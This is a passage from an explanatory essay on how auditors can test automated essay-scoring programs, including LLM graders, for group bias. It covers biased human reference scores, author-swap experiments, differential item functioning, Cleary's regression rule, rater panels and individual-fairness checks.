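| +0.15 | Program too lenient on B | Raters too harsh on B by at least 0.07 |

If raters were more than 0.23 points too harsh on group B, the program would also be too harsh, and the last verdict would be the opposite of the truth.

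With the same standard deviation of 0.8, the experiments described in the previous section would give a gap of about 0.06 points on Quinn's vague scale and an average of about 0.18 in Malouff and Thorsteinsson's collection. A bias of 0.06 against group B would not change any of the three verdicts. A bias of 0.18 would overturn the verdicts of "fair" and "too lenient" but strengthen "too harsh", because the program would then be 0.38 points too harsh instead of 0.20. An auditor who suspects the raters of prejudice against a group can therefore trust a finding that the program is even harsher on it, and should be most careful with a verdict of "fair".

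Scoring more essays reduces random error but not uncertainty about rater bias. If automated and human scores typically differ by 0.6 points, the difference between the gap between groups in automated scores and the same gap in human scores has a random error of about 0.03 points with 1,000 essays per group and about 0.01 with 10,000.

For error rates and other more complicated measures, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built software that finds the worst case for a given amount of bias. Their main example is a company that trains a program to predict performance reviews from CVs and checks its fairness against the same reviews, which are often discriminatory. More than two-thirds of 14 datasets commonly used to study fairness had an outcome like this, which only stands in for what people care about.

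Small amounts of bias were often enough to make a fairness check uninformative. In one case, Fawkes and colleagues allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing from the data, and the worst-case difference in error rates reached its largest possible value. Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it barely depends on the outcome labels. It compares only how often the program gives each group a positive result, and equal rates do not make a test fair when groups differ in skill.

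These worst cases assume that the errors fall wherever they do the most damage, which is unlikely, so the ranges can be too wide to be useful. Extra assumptions narrow the ranges, but wrong ones give false confidence. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding more, so that readers can see which ones produce the result.

For an essay test, the auditor should choose the range of plausible rater bias before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the conclusion can propose a bias just large enough to reverse it.

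### "No worse than the human raters"

One could argue that somebody has to mark the essays, so a program no worse than the human raters is good enough. If the question is whether replacing the raters would leave any group worse off, the human scores are the right comparison even if they are biased, because they are what test takers would otherwise get. If the copying program replaced the raters, group B's average would stay at 2.7, and the auditor can establish this without knowing what scores test takers deserved.

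Agreement with human raters doesn't show whether group B gets the scores it deserves. The testing company can truthfully say that the program is as fair as its raters, but not that the program is fair. A university that rejects applicants from group B because of their scores has the same reason to worry about the 0.3-point deduction whether a person or a program made it.

Equal averages can also hide people who lose from the change. In the spelling-pattern example, group A's average falls by only 0.10 points, but half of that loss comes from the fifth of its writers who use the pattern. They lose 0.24 points, although the raters would have scored them correctly.

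The comparison also goes out of date. If the company retrains its raters and removes their bias, a program that learned from the old scores will go on taking 0.3 points off group B's essays. It will still match the old scores perfectly, so anyone who claims it is no worse than human raters should specify which raters and when they scored the essays.

Programs could be better scorers than people. NCIEA's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* describes a rater who is impressed by something the scoring rules don't reward, or by something that fits the rater's own beliefs, and doesn't notice that a required element is missing. A program trained on scores from hundreds of raters is less likely to learn one rater's quirk.

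But a rule of "no worse than the raters" is a poor way to recognise an improvement. If it means that group averages must match the raters' averages, it excludes the accurate program along with the bad ones. If it means only that no group may score lower than before, it admits the accurate program, but also one that gives group B 0.3 points more than it deserves. Both programs score group B higher than the raters did, so the human scores can't show which one is accurate.

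## Ways to test fairness that do not rest on human scores alone

To tell an accurate program from one that gives group B 0.3 points too much, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from the raters. Several checks can provide some of this evidence, but each relies on something else that can also be biased, such as the rest of the test or a professor's grades.

### Changing the apparent author

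Experimenters have long tested teachers for bias by giving them identical work under different names, and automated scorers can be tested the same way. The auditor submits one essay several times, changing only the description of its writer. Any systematic difference in the scores must come from the description, so the auditor does not need to know what score the essay deserved. The auditor must still assume that the description suggests the intended group and nothing else.

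Baldwin, in *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which of two pupils with the same total on a 20-question test should win a mathematics award. One pupil had a first name far more common among Black Americans, such as Latoya, and the other a name more common among white Americans, such as Susan. Baldwin submitted each pair of answer sheets four times, swapping which pupil had which sheet and whose name came first, so that neither the answers nor the name order could favour a group.

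In 2,000 prompts asking for a choice between tied pupils, GPT-3.5 picked the pupil with the Black name in 1,061 of the 1,596 cases where it made a choice, or 66.5%. GPT-4 picked 291 pupils with Black names and 276 with white names, a difference that chance easily explains. But it declined to choose in the other 1,433 cases, which a marking program can't do. This test is also unusually sensitive, because a tie can be decided by a slight preference that might never move an essay from a 3 to a 4.

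The way a student is described can affect the result. Baldwin used names because GPT-3.5, when told the pupils' race outright, was less likely to choose and more likely to remark that race was irrelevant. *Racist or just biased?* (2024), on Punya Mishra's blog, describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave higher scores to a student described as Black but lower scores to one who had attended "an inner-city school". Many Americans would take "inner-city school" as a hint that the student was Black, so an auditor who tried only one description could have reported either a bonus or a penalty.

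*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, a 2026 conference paper, tested ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 on writing by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16. The models scored each text out of 100, with and without a rubric, and with and without demographic details about the writer. Adding the demographic details raised scores by about 2.2 points on average, while adding the rubric lowered them by about 3. When the models were given both, scores were close to those they gave with neither.

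The paper interprets the increase as possible overcorrection, in which newer models inflate the scores of marginalised students to seem fair. Its figures don't support that well. White students gained 1.73 points and Hispanic students 1.75, so adding personal details barely changed the gap between them. Black and Asian students had no significant gain, but their groups may have been too small to show one. The researchers also added each writer's own details instead of swapping them, and they invented the details about religion and economic status because nobody had collected them. The study shows that personal details can change a score, which is a good reason to keep them out of the prompt.

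One way to test fairness is to keep an essay the same and change only the description of its writer. FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds* describes how a Stanford team gave 600 middle-school essays to four AI models, then submitted each essay 12 more times with different descriptions of the writer. The team measured the models' written feedback, not scores, but the design would work for scores too. Schools may need such tests even if no teacher enters a student's background. Education Week (2026) reports a researcher's concern that nobody knows what information AI tools can access once schools connect them to their learning-management systems.

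To summarise the results of such swaps, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), a study of programs that grade call-centre staff, uses the flip rate (how often a swap changes the judgment) and the mean absolute score difference. Both measures can make inconsistency look like bias. Suppose changing the name raises 20 of 100 essay scores by one point and lowers another 20 by one point. The flip rate is 40% and the mean absolute difference is 0.4, but the name has no average effect. If the program also changes 40 scores when it marks the same essays twice under the same name, the name may have had no effect at all. An auditor should therefore also have the program mark every essay twice under one name, and report the average difference between names with its sign.

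A swap can't detect bias that depends on the writing itself. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could often infer writers' backgrounds from their essays alone. When it guessed, it was right about gender 86–96% of the time and about first-language background 75–87% of the time. On some essay sets, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly, but biases remained when it hadn't. These errors are measured against human scores, so some of the error could come from the raters. The Hechinger Report describes a similar comparison of GPT-4o with human raters on 13,121 essays, which raised the possibility of bias against Asian Americans even though neither the model nor the raters were told the writers' race.

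### Comparing people who do equally well on the rest of the test

Most large tests include parts, such as multiple-choice reading questions, that a computer can mark without judgment. An auditor can use those parts to match people of similar ability across groups, then compare their automated scores on the parts that need judgment. If equally able people from different groups tend to get different scores on a question, that question has differential item functioning (DIF).

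In this invented example, the auditor sorts test takers into two bands by their results on the rest of the test:

| Band | Share of group B in the band | Average automated score, group A | Average automated score, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 60% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Upper | 40% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Weighting each band's difference by the proportion of group B's members who fall in that band gives 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.12 points. With a standard deviation of 0.8, that is −0.15 standard deviations. On a customary scale, DIF is weak if its absolute value is below 0.17, moderate from 0.17 to 0.25 and strong above that.

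Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, applied a more sensitive version to automated speaking scores. They trained a BERT model to score computer transcripts of 9,505 answers that American pupils in grades 2 and 3 gave to one question. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates how hard it is to earn each score on the question and how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. The question shows DIF if these values differ between two groups after allowing for overall proficiency. None of the 14 comparisons by gender and home language was statistically significant.

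This reassurance is weaker than it seems because half the answers lasted under five seconds and about three-quarters earned the top score, which leaves little room for groups to differ. The difference in difficulty values between children from Vietnamese-speaking homes and Spanish speakers also came close to significance. Its p-value was 0.0025, and the cut-off for the smallest of the 14 p-values was 0.0018 because the researchers had set the false discovery rate at 2.5%. At the more usual 5%, the cut-off would have been 0.0036 and the difference would have counted as significant.

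They also dropped 642 answers for which the speech recogniser returned no text. Some of these recordings were silent, but in others children had whispered. If children in one group whisper more often, a program in real use would fail them and this check would miss it.

DIF analysis assumes that the rest of the test is fair. If the reading questions are also too hard on group B, its members are better than their results suggest, and a program that scores them too harshly can look fair. The analysis also assumes that the rest of the test measures the same skill as the task being checked. A group that speaks better than it reads would show DIF on a speaking task even if the scorer were fair. If the rest of the test includes essays scored by people, the analysis still depends partly on human raters.

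### Comparing scores with something outside the test

A writing test is meant to show how well people write elsewhere, so an auditor can check whether a given score goes with the same performance outside the test in every group. Under Cleary's 1968 rule, the auditor fits a line for each group that predicts an outside measure, such as college grades, from the test score. The test is fair if the lines have the same slope, the same intercept and the same spread of errors around them.

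Suppose the lines for an automated score M are

group A: grade = 1.00 + 0.50 × M

group B: grade = 1.15 + 0.50 × M

With a score of 3, a writer from group A can expect a grade of 2.50 and one from group B 2.65. Group B's writers do better than their scores predict, so the program has scored them too low, by 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.3 points. The rule can also distinguish the accurate program from the one that scores group B 0.3 points too high. The accurate program would produce the same line for both groups, while the other would put group B's line 0.15 lower.

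Random error complicates this check too, because a larger share of the high scores in the group with the lower average is due to luck. Those test takers later earn lower grades than their scores predict, so a fair program seems too generous to that group. If reliability is 0.66 within each group and group B deserves an average 0.5 points lower than group A's, a program that is about 0.26 points too harsh on group B would produce the same line relating scores to later grades in both groups and satisfy Cleary's rule.

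Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, collected outside evidence on about 900 people who had each written two GRE essays. They compared human scores and e-rater's scores with other signs of writing skill. These are some of the correlations:

| Outside measure | One human reader | Two human readers | e-rater | One reader and e-rater |
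|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained essay readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| The same coursework, as professors graded it | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Accomplishments, such as publishing an article | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Powers and colleagues found that human readers did better than e-rater on most measures. Their lead was largest where trained essay readers had also graded the coursework, and small where professors had. Readers with similar training may share tastes as well as standards, so agreement between them is less independent than it looks. The researchers didn't break the results down by group, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of score satisfies Cleary's rule.

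Automated scores can also agree with an outside measure more closely than human scores do. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Landauer and others in which automated essay scores correlated at 0.81 with a short-answer test on the same topic, while human scores correlated at 0.70. If those researchers had treated the human scores as correct, they would have counted some of the program's advantage as error.

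The correlations in the table are low, so Cleary's rule needs large samples. If the automated score correlates at 0.3 with the outside measure, a bias of 0.10 standard deviations in the score shifts the group's regression line by only 0.03 standard deviations of that measure. An auditor would need about 16,000 people in each group to detect such a shift reliably. A large testing company may have that many test takers, but it seldom has their later grades.

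The auditor also has to trust the outside measure. College instructors who dislike the same grammar as the raters will give lower grades to the same students, and a program that has learned that dislike will predict those grades equally well for everyone. Published work and other achievements depend less on one person's opinion of an essay, but they also depend on opportunity, which may differ between groups.

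### Paying for better human scores

When the auditor has no other parts of the test and no later grades to use, the only option is to improve the human reference. One way is to have many raters score each essay in a small random sample. If single scores have a reliability of 0.66, the average of ten raters has a reliability of about 0.95. In the earlier comparison of essays with the same human score, the false gap between groups A and B would shrink from 0.17 points to about 0.02.

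Panels are expensive. Collecting ten scores for each of 500 essays from each of two groups takes 10,000 ratings, enough to score 10,000 essays once. If the auditor only wants to compare group averages, single scores are the better use of the money. With the figures from the PRMSE example (an error variance of 0.24 for a rater and a mean squared error of 0.09 for the program), a group's average gap between program and human scores would have a standard error of about 0.015 points with 500 essays scored ten times each, and about 0.008 with 5,000 essays scored once each. Panels are worth their cost when the auditor needs to know the right score for particular essays, or to compare essays of equal quality.

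Neither design removes a bias that all the raters share, but choosing raters with different backgrounds might. Suppose most raters take 0.3 points off essays with features of a certain dialect, but raters who grew up with the dialect don't. A panel with half of each would still be 0.15 points too harsh on average, so reporting the two halves separately is more useful. If they differ by 0.3 on group B's essays and not at all on group A's, at least one kind of rater is treating the groups differently. The auditor still needs an argument about the construct to decide which, since the raters who know the dialect could be too lenient. And if all the raters learned to write at similar universities and trained on the same rubric, they may share a bias that their different backgrounds don't expose.

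A cheaper option is to adjust the existing scores for each rater's habits. If essays go to raters at random and one rater's average is 2.8 while another's is 3.2, the auditor can add 0.2 to the first rater's scores and subtract 0.2 from the second's. Many-facet Rasch analysis makes the same kind of adjustment with a statistical model. Masaki Uto and Masashi Okano proposed training scoring programs on scores adjusted by this kind of model, so that what the program learns doesn't depend on which rater happened to mark each essay.

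The adjustment needs no extra ratings if the raters' work overlaps enough to compare them. It can correct scores when stricter raters marked more of one group's essays, but it can't correct for harshness that all the raters share.

### Giving similar answers similar scores

Most of the checks so far compare groups, but an auditor may not know which group each writer belongs to. Individual fairness avoids this problem by requiring that similar people, or here similar essays, get similar treatment. Doewes, Saxena and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness Evaluation for Automated Essay Scoring System*, tested for it on 1,569 stories about patience by American seventh-graders.

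They turned each essay into a list of numbers and measured how far apart every two essays were, on a scale from 0 to 1. They put the scores on the same scale. A pair passes if

difference between the two scores ≤ distance between the two essays

On a scale from 0 to 6, for example, scores of 4 and 5 differ by one-sixth of the scale, or about 0.17. Two essays with those scores pass if they are 0.2 apart and fail if they are 0.1 apart. With 1,569 essays, there are about 1.23 million pairs to check.

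The result depended heavily on how the researchers turned essays into numbers. These figures are for one of their three types of scoring model, along with its quadratic weighted kappa with human scores:

| How the researchers represented the essays | Pairs that passed | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and short phrases | 99.0% | 0.708 |
| The same counts, with more weight on rare words | 99.9% | 0.703 |
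| Sentence-BERT, a neural network | 94.7% | 0.722 |
| LASER, another neural network | 53.9% | 0.767 |

Across all three types of model, the share of pairs that passed ranged from 51.7% to 99.9%. Doewes and colleagues warn against comparing representations by this share. Word counts put most pairs of essays far apart, so almost any difference in scores was small enough to pass. LASER put many essays close together, which made the test much harder to pass. A program that gave every essay a 3 would pass for every pair under all four representations.

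So the auditor has to trust the measure of distance, which can be wrong in ways that affect groups differently. Two essays with the same argument, one in standard English and one in African American English, share fewer words than two essays in the same dialect. A measure based on words puts them further apart, so a program can score them differently and still pass the test. The test needs a measure that reflects only the construct, but building one would require solving most of the scoring problem.

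Making similar pairs on purpose is more practical than searching for them. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each in three styles while trying to keep the content the same. They asked two open models to score the answers from 1 to 10 and told them explicitly not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English. These are the average losses on the 20 essays:

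| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Phrasing typical of non-native speakers | 1.35 | 0.90 |

LLaMA took about two points off nearly every essay for informal language. In mathematics and programming, most of the changes made no significant difference. Swapping the author's identity would not have revealed any of this, because the models had no information about the writers.

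The auditor has to trust the rewriter to change an answer's style without changing its quality. Anyone can check that "2x = 8, so x = 4" is still right in slang. It is harder to be sure that an essay's argument is as clear and precise after someone has made it chatty, so part of the penalty could be for a real loss of quality. Lost quality is a less convincing explanation for the penalty on grammar errors, and it seems too small to account for losses of two points out of ten.

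Not all scoring systems behave this way. The system in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* marks short answers about how to handle a described situation, and its scores were generally robust to spelling errors, meaningless padding and differences in writing sophistication. Repeating large passages within an answer usually lowered its score, whereas earlier studies had found that this raised scores from systems not based on language models. The system's developers designed it for one kind of test, with what that test was meant to measure in mind, while Jadhav and colleagues gave general-purpose models a single prompt.

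### When two checks disagree

An auditor could reach two conflicting conclusions about the program in the 2023 study by Kwako and colleagues. Their BERT model scored American pupils' spoken English from computer transcripts, with no recording, name or other information about the speaker. An author swap would therefore find no difference in scores, because two pupils with identical transcripts must get the same score.

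The DIF analysis found that in grades 9 to 12, the human scores differed by about 0.2 standard deviations between Spanish speakers and equally proficient pupils with other first languages. The program's differences were 0.025 larger. Both sets of differences are moderate on the customary scale. Spanish speakers, who made up more than four-fifths of test takers that year, did worse in most cases.

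The two results are compatible because they concern different things. The swap shows that the program doesn't react to who is speaking except through the words in the transcript. The DIF analysis shows that equally proficient groups nevertheless get different scores. At least four explanations would fit:

- The other groups may really speak better than their reading and writing results suggest.
- The reading, writing and listening sections may favour Spanish speakers, which would make them look more proficient than they are.
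- The raters may have reacted to accents, and the program may have learned to mark down wording that is common among speakers with those accents.
- The speech recogniser may have garbled some groups' answers. In grades 9 to 12, it made about 26 errors per 100 words for Vietnamese speakers and 9 for Arabic speakers.

Kwako and colleagues consider the last explanation unlikely because the program's scores stayed close to those of raters who had heard the recordings, but they can't choose among the others. Accents may still have affected the human scores, even though the program had no access to accents and didn't reduce the differences. A program that learned from affected scores could reproduce the effect from wording alone, and the researchers acknowledge that raters may have been biased.

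The extra 0.025 is the difference between the human and automated figures, so it measures only how far the program departs from the raters. Any unfairness in the matching affects both figures alike, but an auditor who relies on the difference to avoid that problem makes the human scores the standard again. By that standard the program does well, with no significant difference from the raters for any single language group.

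Each check rules out a different explanation, so it would make no sense to average them or count how many the program passes. The next step is to have trained raters score a sample of the transcripts without hearing the recordings. If the group differences shrink, the original raters were probably reacting to something in the sound, and the company should not keep training programs on their scores. If the differences stay the same, the auditor can look for their cause in the words or in the matching. Until then, the auditor can report that the program ignores the speaker's identity and that it reproduces and slightly enlarges an unexplained group difference in the human scores.
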